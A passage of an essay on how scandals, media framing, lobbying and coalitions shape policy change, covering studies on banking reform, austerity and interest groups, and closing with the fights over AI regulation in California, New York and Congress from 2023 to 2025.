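An earlier experiment in Australia shows how far apart emotions and policy views can be. In 2018 a royal commission, a type of public inquiry, exposed banks that had charged customers for services they never provided. That December, for *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, Culpepper and Lee showed articles about the scandal to part of a sample of 1,200 Australians. One article focused on the victims, as the Labor opposition did, and another on weak regulators, as the governing Liberals did. The third combined both themes and blamed both parties for letting the banks capture the system.

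All three articles made people angry and disgusted. The ones about victims and capture raised both emotions by about one point on a five-point scale, and supporters of the two parties reacted almost identically. Yet none of the articles clearly changed views on bank regulation in the sample as a whole. With only about 240 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as the one found in 2020. Even so, a campaigner would be disappointed that articles which raised anger by about a point changed policy views too little to detect.

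The exception was the article about capture, which increased support for regulation among people who identified with no party. Culpepper and Lee had expected it to be the weakest of the three because it mixed two competing messages. Only a quarter of the sample had no party, so roughly 60 of them could have read it, and a result from so few people could easily be due to chance. The 2020 experiments gave the result some support, since the capture version worked most consistently across countries.

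### Newspapers and the deficit

Bank scandals are a fairly easy subject because hardly anyone defends the culprits. Austerity is more divisive, and it brings the question back to the debt account in Britain. In *Making Austerity Popular*, Barnes and Hicks (2018) argue that newspapers and politicians do not give voters neutral information about the deficit, and that the way they present it affects how voters understand their own interests. Blyth makes the same claim about manufacturers.

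Barnes and Hicks offer three kinds of evidence from 2010 to 2015. In the British Election Study, a large survey of voters, attitudes to the deficit differed with people's choice of newspaper, even among supporters of the same party. A computer analysis of two newspapers found that they covered government borrowing differently, in ways that matched their readers' views. Neither finding shows whether the attitudes or the choice of newspaper came first, since people who worry about debt may choose a newspaper that presents it as a problem. So Barnes and Hicks also ran an experiment.

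*The media and Attitudes to Austerity* (2018), a post by the economist Simon Wren-Lewis on the blog Mainly Macro, describes a survey experiment in which everyone read a short text about the deficit. One group's text included a Guardian-style paragraph suggesting that austerity might be unnecessary, and another's included a Telegraph-style paragraph drawing parallels with Greece. The control group's text had neither. People who read the Guardian-style paragraph thought cutting the deficit was less urgent than the control group did. The Telegraph-style paragraph made no difference.

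Barnes and Hicks think the second paragraph failed because British people had already heard its argument so often. If so, the control group was in effect a second Telegraph group, and the debt account had already persuaded so many people that the experiment could not measure its effect. But the same result would appear if the comparison with Greece were unconvincing. Running the test when the debt account is less dominant would distinguish the two explanations, and later researchers have more or less done this.

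Bremer, Cavaillé and colleagues, in *The Limits of Public Support for Fiscal Consolidation*, surveyed about 2,000 British people in December 2021 and a similar number in the summer of 2022, after the government had borrowed heavily during the pandemic. Some watched an animated video saying that Britain's debt was on an unsustainable path, and others watched one saying that low interest rates made it affordable. In the first survey, the alarming video raised an index of worry about debt by 0.37 standard deviations, and the reassuring one lowered it by 0.43. Both effects were more than twice as large as those of the scandal articles, perhaps because a professionally designed video holds people's attention better than a mock news story.

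So the argument for cutting debt could still persuade people, which suggests that it is neither unusually persuasive nor unusually weak. But the video was a different and probably better message than the Telegraph paragraph, so comparing the two does not show why the paragraph failed.

### Do frames outweigh material stakes?

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations seem more important than others. In *Why Austerity?*, Bansak, Bechtel and Margalit (2021) compared how much frames, people's economic circumstances and the content of the policy affect support for austerity. Their first survey, in May 2015, covered about 14,800 people in France, Greece, Italy, Spain and Britain. A majority in every country said the government should cut spending and reduce debt rather than spend more and accept higher debt.

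People's economic position explained very little of their support for cuts. The unemployed, public employees and people on benefits, who presumably had most to lose, were about as likely to favour cuts as otherwise similar people. Political views mattered somewhat more, but about half of the far left in Greece and Spain still preferred cuts.

The reason given for cutting spending hardly mattered either. Each respondent read one of five. One economic reason was that cuts would restore investors' confidence, and the other was that they would stimulate growth and bring in revenue. The remaining three were that an overspent household has to tighten its belt, that nobody can spend their way out of debt, and that only painful cuts could make amends for living beyond one's means. These three did better than the economic arguments only in Britain.

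This counts against the view that the household comparison made austerity popular, but it does not show that narratives are weak. Everyone in the experiment read an argument for cuts and none for spending. The five reasons are all versions of the debt account, so the experiment compared ways of telling one story, whereas Hay's claim is about what happens when one story prevails over another.

In January 2019 Bansak and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, in which 3,950 people in Italy and Spain judged pairs of invented policy packages whose features varied at random. Each package combined cuts of 0 to 30 per cent in five areas of spending with increases of 0 to 30 per cent in three taxes, and each person judged twenty packages. With so many random combinations, the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised or lowered support for a package.

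| Change in the package | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Pensions cut by 21–25% instead of 0–5% | About 10 points lower |
| Welfare cut by 21–25% instead of 0–5% | Less than about 5 points lower |
| Public-sector jobs cut by 21–25% instead of 0–5% | Little or none |
| Larger cuts in defence | Higher |
| Endorsement by a party slightly further from one's own, instead of one with the same position | 10–20 points lower |

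Voters who barely distinguished between justifications therefore cared a lot about which programmes the government cut. Income, age and education also helped predict support for a specific package, though they had done little to predict support for austerity in general. That makes sense if people cannot tell what they would lose from "less spending" but can tell what they would lose from a smaller pension. Material stakes seem to matter more as the policy becomes more concrete, roughly as Blyth's argument about uncertainty implies.

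The party's endorsement mattered at least as much as a deep cut in pensions. It influenced people without a narrative, since the party label showed who was in favour but not why. This kind of influence also helps whoever can win over party leaders, which usually takes a coalition.

Bansak and colleagues think that governments get away with austerity by designing it carefully. They estimated that 47 per cent of Italians would back the package Italy had adopted, and about 50 per cent of Spaniards would back Spain's. Average support for random packages was only about 42 per cent in Italy and 36 per cent in Spain. However, a random package changed each of the eight items by an average of 15 per cent, which is extremely harsh, so the real packages may have done better partly because they were milder. The package that Greece's creditors had largely imposed, which cut pensions by about 20 per cent,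 won 44 per cent support in Italy.

People respond differently to losses they actually suffer. Social Europe's *Austerity Erodes The Governments That Impose It* reports that an austerity package raises the short-term chance of a general strike by 7.8 percentage points, and that of protests against the government by 7.5. Governments also lose approval, especially if they act during a downturn or rely only on spending cuts. Bansak and colleagues cite several studies in which governments did not systematically lose office after austerity. These findings are compatible, since a government may be unpopular for a year and still win the next election.

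Bremer and colleagues found the same gap in Britain between answers to general and concrete questions. About two thirds of their sample called government debt a serious problem, but fewer than a fifth would put reducing it ahead of spending on the National Health Service. When people could add a message to a letter to the chancellor, 4 per cent asked for less debt or borrowing and 18 per cent for more help with the cost of living. Many people seem to accept that the country has a debt problem without accepting the sacrifices needed to reduce it.

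Even then, the videos had some effect. Of those who saw the reassuring video, 23 per cent wrote in favour of more help, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw no video. The alarming video raised the share who wrote in favour of less debt from 3 to 6 per cent. When people had to choose between reducing debt and tackling climate change, the videos moved opinion by 6 to 9 points. A change of that size could decide a close contest, but far more people would still prioritise the health service than the debt.

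### A month later

Most of these measurements were taken in the same session as the message. Bremer and colleagues questioned their second sample again a month later. People who had watched the reassuring video still differed from the control group, while those who had watched the alarming one no longer clearly did. The remaining effects were too uncertain to show that one had outlasted the other. An effect that lasts a month after a single viewing is quite impressive, but it may not last the year that a bill can take to pass.

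Opposing messages probably cancel much of the remaining effect. The two British videos pushed opinion by similar amounts in opposite directions, so a public that heard both equally often might end up with roughly the opinions it started with. This is an inference, since no participant watched both, but it suggests that a narrative has its largest effect when people mostly hear one side. How often they hear each side depends on money, access to the media and whether political leaders agree with one another. Bremer and colleagues conclude that voters are unlikely to be the source of Britain's long consensus on reducing debt, because either argument can sway them.

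This supports the materialist argument about sponsors. It also weakens a common defence of austerity, that governments were only giving voters what they wanted.

### From the Goldman Sachs hearings to the Dodd–Frank Act

The effects in experiments are small, but a real scandal can fill the news for weeks and reach almost everyone, including politicians. The best-documented example is the passage of the Dodd–Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The House of Representatives passed its version in December 2009. In the Senate, Democrats and their allies held 59 seats, one short of the 60 votes needed to stop the minority from blocking a vote on the bill with a filibuster.

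Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, chaired a subcommittee that could demand documents from companies. It obtained about two million emails from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which, according to Pepper Culpepper, expected nobody to read them all. Levin's staff found messages about Timberwolf, a bundle of risky mortgage debt that the bank was selling to clients while reducing its own exposure to such debt. One message called Timberwolf a "shitty deal". At a televised hearing on 27 April 2010, Levin asked the bank's finance chief how he felt about that phrase, and he answered that it was unfortunate to have it in an email.

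The hearing turned a complicated subject into a simple story. In *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, Culpepper and Lee show that Goldman and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, came to represent finance in American news coverage. In a 2016 online experiment, people who read an article focused on Blankfein had more negative feelings, blamed banks more for the crisis and wanted more regulation than a control group did.

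Republican senators blocked debate on the bill on 26 April, on the day of the hearing and again on the day after it, then let the debate begin that evening. Culpepper told Grossmann that the senators disliked the bill as much as before but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television. The law that passed in July was also tougher on banks' trading with their own money, which Levin had pressed for.

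The timing fits this account, but in the same two weeks the federal securities regulator sued Goldman for fraud, on 16 April, and the Republicans' chief negotiator said he had obtained assurances about future bailouts. Since the Democrats needed only one more vote, some version of the bill might well have passed without the emails. Only three Republican senators voted for the final law, so the hearing did not win over most of the party.

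If Culpepper is right, the narrative changed the political consequences for senators of acting on their beliefs about banks, but not the beliefs themselves. A rationalist could accept this, because politicians who want to be re-elected will respond to angry voters. But in that case, the senators' interest in dropping the filibuster came from a story about one bank, and an analyst who knew only their donors and districts in March would not have predicted it.

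In 2018 Congress loosened the Dodd-Frank Act with the votes of Republicans and some Democrats. The act had automatically applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion of assets, and Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which benefited from the change, failed in 2023 with about $200 billion of assets. Most of the act survived. Culpepper expects business to wear down any law that a scandal produces once people stop paying attention, as the argument about quiet politics implies.

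### Persistent people and failed scandals

Culpepper and Lee generalise from cases like this in their book *Billionaire Backlash* (2026). In their view, many voters are already unhappy with large companies, but each assumes that nothing will come of it. When a scandal breaks, everyone learns the same thing at the same time and sees that others are angry too. Politicians then become temporarily willing to act, but somebody still has to have a proposal ready.

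They call such people policy entrepreneurs, and think the successful ones are all tenacious. One was Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer who collected signatures for a public vote on a privacy law. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. State legislators expected Mactaggart's proposal to win, so they passed their own privacy law, which they could amend later. When companies tried to weaken it, Mactaggart wrote a second proposal that legislators could only strengthen, and about 56 per cent of voters approved it in 2020. According to Culpepper, Amazon then drafted a weaker law for Virginia to help keep California's from becoming the national standard.

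Timing also matters. When Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American technology companies had shared data with intelligence agencies, the European Parliament was already considering a privacy law that lobbyists had filled with loopholes, and members tightened it. The Obama administration had no bill ready, and public anger had passed by the time it produced one.

Other scandals did not lead to change. In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had accurately predicted global warming since the late 1970s, while the company stressed uncertainty about it. Culpepper and Lee later showed people this story. Readers in Britain, France and Germany wanted more climate regulation, as did American Democrats, but Republicans did not. Climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States by 2015. A scandal in Louisiana involving Sasol, a South African energy company, also failed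 to unite people across political lines.

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, left-leaning media blamed a lack of regulation, while right-leaning media blamed the greed of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had given heavily to Democrats. Their audiences blamed different causes and so favoured different remedies, much as supporters of the debt and growth accounts did in Britain. They divided even though both parties' supporters agreed that Bankman-Fried was guilty of fraud, and few people had fixed opinions, since more than 70 per cent said they knew little about cryptocurrency.

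The failures make the book more convincing, but they also weaken its emphasis on tenacity. Culpepper attributes them to party loyalty and divided media, not to a lack of determined people, and the campaigners against Exxon were determined. Showing that tenacity makes the difference would require comparing more and less tenacious advocates after similar scandals. The book shows that a scandal can help produce a law, but not how often this happens, and Lee told Grossmann that the average effect on reform might be small if researchers pooled every corporate scandal.

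### Warnings about AI

Researchers have begun to run similar tests of narratives about artificial intelligence. Some critics say that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of present harm or as beneficial.

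The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern whatever they had read. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this as support for a general rule that claims that one worry distracts from another are usually false.

That claim goes beyond what the experiments show, which is that one person can hold both worries at once. A parliament has a limited number of days for debate and a newspaper has one front page, so the two causes could still compete for time and space. The co-author Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that the long-term debate does not automatically reduce attention to present problems.

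In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should lead with harms close to home. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see themselves in the story.

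This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding about what worries people most. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have a practical reason to want the right answer but also a stake in the strategy they recommend. The message that raises the most concern, which is what this result identifies, may not be the one that wins support for the rule a campaigner wants. Someone who fears for their job may ask for retraining or unemployment benefits, and neither would make an advanced AI system safer. Changing the harm that a story emphasises may therefore change the policy people think is needed.

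Concern also doesn't guarantee support, as the angry Australians showed. The austerity experiments suggest that a better test of support for AI rules would describe specific rules and vary what they would cost, who would pay, and which party endorses them. If voters respond to AI as they did to austerity, the party's endorsement could matter as much as the warning.

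## Studies of lobbying and coalition building

Research on lobbying often has the same weakness as research on scandals. Scholars and journalists study the campaigns that made news, so their work cannot show how often campaigns succeed. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this problem by taking a random sample of the issues Washington lobbyists were working on. They picked organisations from official lobbying reports, giving the busiest ones the best chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

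They grouped the people and organisations active on each issue into "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. Sixty of the issues had exactly two sides, typically one that wanted a change and one that defended the existing policy. About 40 per cent of the advocates were government officials. In much lobbying, therefore, officials and outside groups who already agree work together to win over other officials.

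After two years, policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues, and after four years it had still not changed on about six in ten. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. An issue's salience, or how much attention it received, made little difference to whether policy changed. The correlation between the two after four years was 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This does not contradict Culpepper's argument about quiet politics, which concerns who wins rather than how often policy changes.

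### Money and existing policy

Baumgartner and colleagues checked how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues won by the side with more of it | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| **Mid-level allies in government, such as committee chairs** | 56% | 55 |
| **Former officials working as lobbyists** | 55% | 40 |
| **Lobbying expenditure** | 52% | 64 |
| **Financial resources of businesses** | 48% | 37 |
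| **Campaign contributions** | 47% | 64 |
| **High-level allies, such as the White House** | 45% | 31 |

They argue that if money bought influence, the richer side would win 80 per cent of the time, or at least 60. It won 52 per cent of the time in a sample of 64 issues. That rules out a true figure of 80 per cent but not 60, because chance alone can easily move the result of a sample this size by 12 points in either direction. Money clearly did not decide most of these disputes, though it may have given the richer side a useful advantage.

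Part of the explanation is that rich groups often work with poor ones. Drug companies and AIDS activists usually fought over drug prices, but they lobbied together for federal spending on AIDS drugs, and both got what they wanted. Each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so a group's own wealth does not predict its success well. Money on one side also tends to attract money to the other. In the dispute over trade with China, for example, both sides had powerful allies.

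The more important explanation is that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying. Suppose an industry spent heavily to win a tax break in 1985, and reformers tried and failed to abolish it in 2000. The industry may have spent very little in 2000, so a study of that year would find that money made no difference, even though money had created the tax break. Baumgartner and colleagues measured what it takes to change policy, and their results are compatible with a system that has favoured the rich for decades.

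Some issues also never reach Congress. The Cato Institute's review of the book noted that money gets a group into the policy debate even if it does not guarantee a win, and that the problems of the poor are absent from the agenda. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2020), in *Polarized Pluralism*, estimated the preferences of more than 2,600 American interest groups from their positions on bills and found a wide range of views with little conservative skew. This is evidence against the view that nearly all lobbyists want the same conservative policies, but such data leave out people without a lobby.

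The study explains failure better than success. In a review, Yackee (2010) wanted to know more about what determines policy change. Baumgartner and colleagues point to elections, outside events and government officials, above all the president. If they are right, campaigners cannot control much of what decides a campaign.

### Four new frames in ninety-eight issues

Lobbyists constantly try to change how people see an issue, and Baumgartner and colleagues tested how often they succeed. The researchers compared the arguments in their original interviews with the arguments people used in the next Congress. A new frame had emerged on only four of the 98 issues, and it had become dominant on only one of them.

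That issue was a 3 per cent tax on phone bills that Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Phone companies wanted to abolish it and recruited nearly a hundred groups, including consumer and Mexican-American organisations. They had no organised opposition, and in May 2000 the House of Representatives passed their bill with only two votes against. Senate leaders gave priority to other bills, and time ran out. By the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, and legislators saw the tax mainly as revenue they needed. So a weaker economy caused the only complete reframing in the sample, and this hurt the side with the better campaign.

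Frames stay stable for several reasons. Opponents answer new arguments quickly. Lobbyists depend on their reputation with legislators' staff, and one who changes arguments every few months starts to look unreliable. Coalitions limit what members can say, because partners have to agree on a change of message. Choosing allies therefore partly means choosing a narrative, as in the model by Eliaz and colleagues.

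The result does not refute Hay, however. Most of the 98 issues were old disputes in which people had long since settled on their arguments, and Baumgartner and colleagues stress that they could not study how an issue is first framed. Hay's claim is about crises, when people have not yet settled on an account. Four years is also a short time for reframing an issue. Their own example of slow reframing is the American death penalty, where DNA tests freed prisoners one by one until newspapers were writing mostly about wrongful convictions. The findings are discouraging for advocates who hope a better slogan will settle a long-running dispute, but much less informative for those facing a new problem.

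### Positions on 42,000 bills

Computers have since made much larger samples possible. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, used the language model GPT-4 to read American lobbying reports from 2009 to 2022. Where a report did not make a group's position clear, a second model predicted it from the group's connections to lobbyists, legislators and bills. This gave them 279,104 positions, taken by 12,032 groups on 42,475 bills.

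About two thirds of these positions were attempts to amend a bill or monitor it. Among the rest, supporting positions outnumbered opposing ones by seven to one. Support rose towards the end on bills that became law, while opposition and demands for amendments rose sharply after a floor vote on bills that passed it but were later vetoed by the president. Kim and colleagues suspect that opponents treat the final stages as their last chance. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' view that defenders of existing policy can save their effort until a bill looks likely to pass. An advocate who meets little resistance at first may therefore be wrong to infer consensus.

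These are correlations, and groups may support bills because they expect them to pass. Presidents also veto very few bills, although bills that failed in floor votes showed a similar pattern. Size mattered most for whether a company took part at all. Companies near the top of the range in number of employees were 19.5 percentage points more likely to lobby than those near the bottom.

Attention and organisation may also reinforce each other. *Policy Influence*, a study of American agency rules, finds that members of Congress are more likely to get involved when advocacy groups mobilise public pressure, and that coalitions that mobilise it are more successful. But groups may save such campaigns for rules they already have a good chance of changing.

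### United and divided business

In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith studied the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies of every size and industry, to test the expectation that business is strongest when it is united. Baumgartner and colleagues report that Smith found the Chamber was largely unable to get what it wanted.

Business tends to unite over the issues on which it is hardest to win, though unity itself does not make it weaker. The Chamber can take a strong position only when it will offend few of its members, which mostly means on broad questions such as health-care costs, labour law and workplace safety. These questions also unite trade unions, consumer groups and environmentalists. The parties disagree about them and voters pay attention, so politicians have more reason to follow public opinion. Smith's findings apply less to the favours that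 a single industry obtains when nobody else is paying attention.

Finance appears to be an exception. In *Leveraged interests*, Pagliari and Young (2014) argue that research on the power of finance has neglected groups outside the regulated industry. The rules on derivatives after the 2008 crisis show why such groups matter. An airline might use a derivative, a contract with a bank, to fix the price of next year's fuel. Regulators wanted both parties to such contracts to put up cash as security, usually through a central clearing house. Airlines and manufacturers objected that this would tie up money they needed for investment. The Dodd–Frank Act largely exempted companies outside finance from the clearing rule when they used derivatives to reduce their own business risks, and in 2015 Congress exempted them from similar cash requirements on contracts that were not cleared.

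Banks benefited because they sell these contracts, and senators unwilling to defend Goldman Sachs publicly could safely defend an airline. But the exemption did not cover the large trade in derivatives among banks, so the allies protected their own interests better than the banks'. The case is compatible with Smith's argument, because few voters follow the rules on clearing derivatives. Young and Pagliari's later *Lobbying to the Rhythm of Wall Street* (2021) describes companies outside finance as vocal and important allies of the industry. But according to their *Capital United*, one industry relatively rarely stands up for another.

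Splits within business give reformers their best opportunities. In the late 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to reduce the sulphur in petrol. Carmakers joined environmental groups in support, because research had shown that cleaner petrol would cut pollution much more than other changes, such as redesigning engines. Small refiners led the opposition, while large ones worried less about the cost and may have welcomed a burden on their smaller competitors. The agency adopted the rule, nobody seriously tried to repeal it, and the Bush administration later extended it to diesel. The research clearly mattered, but the remedy it supported was also one that carmakers would not have to pay for.

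American banks have repeatedly lost lobbying fights to credit unions, non-profit lenders that serve a defined group of members. Banks have tried for decades to restrict who may join. They have more money and more lobbyists, but credit unions have a friendly small-town image and their own federal regulator. Structural power is little help to the banks here because the economy would suffer if they stopped lending, but not if some of their customers moved to a credit union.

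Alliances with business also have drawbacks. The environmentalists who worked with carmakers on sulphur had to avoid arguments about the other clean-air rules on which environmentalists and carmakers disagreed. A company that supports a rule because it hurts a competitor will want the version that hurts the competitor most, which may not be the version that best protects the public.

### Words that attract allies

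Advocates can also look for an idea that groups with different interests will all support. The political scientists Béland and Cox call such ideas "coalition magnets". A magnet must be ambiguous enough for each group to find its own aims in it, and a powerful promoter must use it to bring the groups together. Their three examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. According to *Sustainability as a “magic concept”*, the vagueness of sustainability was part of a political bargain in the United Nations' Brundtland report of 1987, which attached environmental concerns to an older debate about economic development.

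Solidarity is the most instructive of the three because it attracted allies to the European Union's asylum policy but failed to keep them together. Under the EU's Dublin rules, one country is responsible for each asylum claim, usually the one where the person first arrived. This places a heavy burden on Italy and Greece. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello's *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas* describes how the European Commission tried to build support for helping them. From 2008 it spoke of solidarity between members, and in 2011 it offered a "toolbox" of money, expert help and voluntary relocation of refugees, from which governments could choose. All the governments endorsed this approach in March 2012.

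More than a million people arrived in 2015, and the Commission proposed that members should have to accept a share of them. Governments now had to say what solidarity meant:

- Southern countries wanted other members to take asylum seekers off their hands.
- Northern countries would consider this only if the southern ones enforced the existing rules and guarded their borders.
- Eastern countries thought solidarity meant helping to keep people out and sending them back.

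Governments outvoted four eastern members that September and promised to relocate a total of 160,000 people, but they moved fewer than 35,000. The word "solidarity" became a liability, because some governments suspected that any mention of it was a way to bring in compulsory relocation by stealth. The EU finally agreed on a new system in 2024, over the objections of Hungary and Poland. It revived the toolbox but required every member to contribute, by accepting people, paying money or sending other help.

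This supports the objection that vague ideas win allies but fail when someone has to draft the law. A government can endorse solidarity without giving anything up, but a draft law has to set how many people each country will take, and then interests matter again.

Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello contrast this failure with the "Europe of Knowledge", a slogan that helped the Commission persuade governments to coordinate education policy from 2000. Germany and France took it to be about youth unemployment and skills, Finland about jobs in technology, and Greece about social cohesion as well as employment. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello think governments trusted the Commission and came to believe that cooperation would serve their interests. A simpler explanation is that the policy consisted of voluntary targets and comparisons, so no government had to give up much. A vague idea may be enough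 to win agreement when the policy can stay vague too. Their evidence comes from documents and earlier research, without interviews, and it cannot really show whether governments changed their beliefs or agreed because they had little to lose.

### Shared beliefs

Paul Sabatier thought that lasting coalitions depend on shared beliefs. In the advocacy coalition framework, which he introduced in 1988, a coalition consists of officials, campaigners, researchers and others who work together for a decade or more. They must share a "policy core" of basic beliefs about a policy, such as how serious air pollution is and whether the government or the market should deal with it, though their general views of life may be quite different. They compromise readily on secondary matters, such as the size of a fine, but hardly ever on the core.

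*Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Policy & Politics, 2023) praises the advocacy coalition framework for covering both "puzzling" and "powering", Hugh Heclo's terms for working out what to do and fighting over who gets their way. This makes the framework useful for this dispute, but for the same reason a successful coalition fits it whether the coalition's arguments or its power made the difference.

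The framework would explain the asylum case by the governments' lack of a shared policy core, since they disagreed about who should be responsible for refugees. It would also predict that the carmakers and environmentalists would stop cooperating after the sulphur rule, whereas environmental groups would stay together. Leifeld and Brandenberger's *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates* likewise describes coalitions as forming around shared normative beliefs, which actors adopt from one another during a debate. Baumgartner and colleagues note that most coalition partners are like-minded, even though the odd alliances attract more comment.

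A materialist can reply that beliefs and interests usually coincide. Oil refiners, for example, tend to believe that fuel rules cost too much, which is also convenient for them. The carmakers are a more informative case, because they normally opposed clean-air rules but supported this one when somebody else would pay. An alliance of interests was enough to win a single rule. Keeping up the pressure for decades is harder, because few companies would support a cause for that long on account of one convenient rule. *The Power of Coalitions* (Eaton and Weir, 2015) reports that between 1980 and 2010 a broad coalition speaking for patients and other beneficiaries became an accepted partner in Californian health policy, which business had previously dominated in private.

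### Dividing effort between attention and organisation

How advocates should divide their effort depends on how attention and organisation combine. In a hypothetical case, a bill passes if and only if legislators give it enough attention and an organised majority supports it. If the chance of attention is 0.8, the chance of an organised majority is 0.1, and the two are independent, the bill's chance of passing is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08.

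| | Chance of success now | After adding 0.1 to attention | After adding 0.1 to organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both needed; attention 0.8, organisation 0.1** | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| **Both needed; attention 0.1, organisation 0.8** | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| **Either is enough; attention 0.8, organisation 0.1** | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| **Either is enough; attention 0.1, organisation 0.8** | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

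When success needs both organisation and attention, effort helps most where the advocate is weakest. In the top row, it is better to improve organisation unless that takes more than eight times as much effort as the same increase in attention. The phone companies' situation was closer to the second row. They had an overwhelming majority in the House and no organised opponents but could not get time in the Senate, so another hundred allies would probably have helped them less than one determined Senate leader.

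The advice changes if either input can replace the other. The campaign then fails only if both are missing, which in the third row has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, and it gains more by strengthening the input that is already stronger. This might describe a campaign with two routes to a law, such as a popular vote that relies on public attention and a quiet deal that relies on allies in the legislature. Most national laws don't have two routes, because a bill needs both a place on the agenda and a majority.

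In practice, attention and an organised majority are rarely independent. The Goldman Sachs hearing drew attention to bank reform and probably also made the reform harder for senators to block. Attention can also mobilise opponents. If a publicity campaign raises the chance of attention from 0.8 to 0.9 but provokes enough resistance to lower the chance of an organised majority from 0.1 to 0.08, the chance of success falls from 0.08 to 0.072.

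## Fights over AI regulation from 2023 to 2026

American campaigners for AI regulation attracted wide attention before they were well organised. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful models, but Congress never passed a licensing law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this early period with the years since, in which the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate AI.

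So prominent people can accept a narrative without a law resulting. Constructivists could answer that their theory is about damage people have already suffered and need to explain, while in 2023 the damage was only predicted. Materialists would say that Altman risked little by supporting a law nobody had drafted. The later fights are better tests because most of them were over a specific text that would have left somebody worse off. They mainly concern "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems at any given time.

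### Two bills in California and one in New York

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. The bill was based on the diagnosis that a powerful model might help someone cause mass deaths, and that companies would not take enough care without a legal duty. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement, co-sponsored it, and the actors' union and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

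Exactly one year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act that December.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties of developers** | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
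| **Maximum fine** | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| **Anthropic's position** | Lukewarm | In favour | In favour |
| **Outcome** | Vetoed | Signed | Signed |

The two California bills had the same author, went to the same governor and rested on nearly the same diagnosis. They differed much more in what they would cost the companies, which favours an explanation based on interests. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 also supports that explanation, though less clearly. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is an argument for a broader law, but the bill he signed also applies only to large developers.

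OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. If so, moving would not have given a developer the kind of outside option that HSBC had in 2008, because escaping the bill would also have meant giving up its Californian customers. Newsom mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he may have worried about their leaving anyway.

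Ideas did contribute to the second bill. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The largest developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so requiring this by law took little away from them. The law was a new option that left the powerful about as well off as before, as in Rodrik's example of Chinese farm reform. CSIS sees published frameworks as the centre of an emerging consensus on frontier models.

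New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million. Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. That law looks like a focal point, because she and most of the companies would have accepted several versions, and California's was the one everybody already knew.

### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025, while New York was debating its bill, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters of the ban said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China catch up. Large technology companies and investors lobbied for it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

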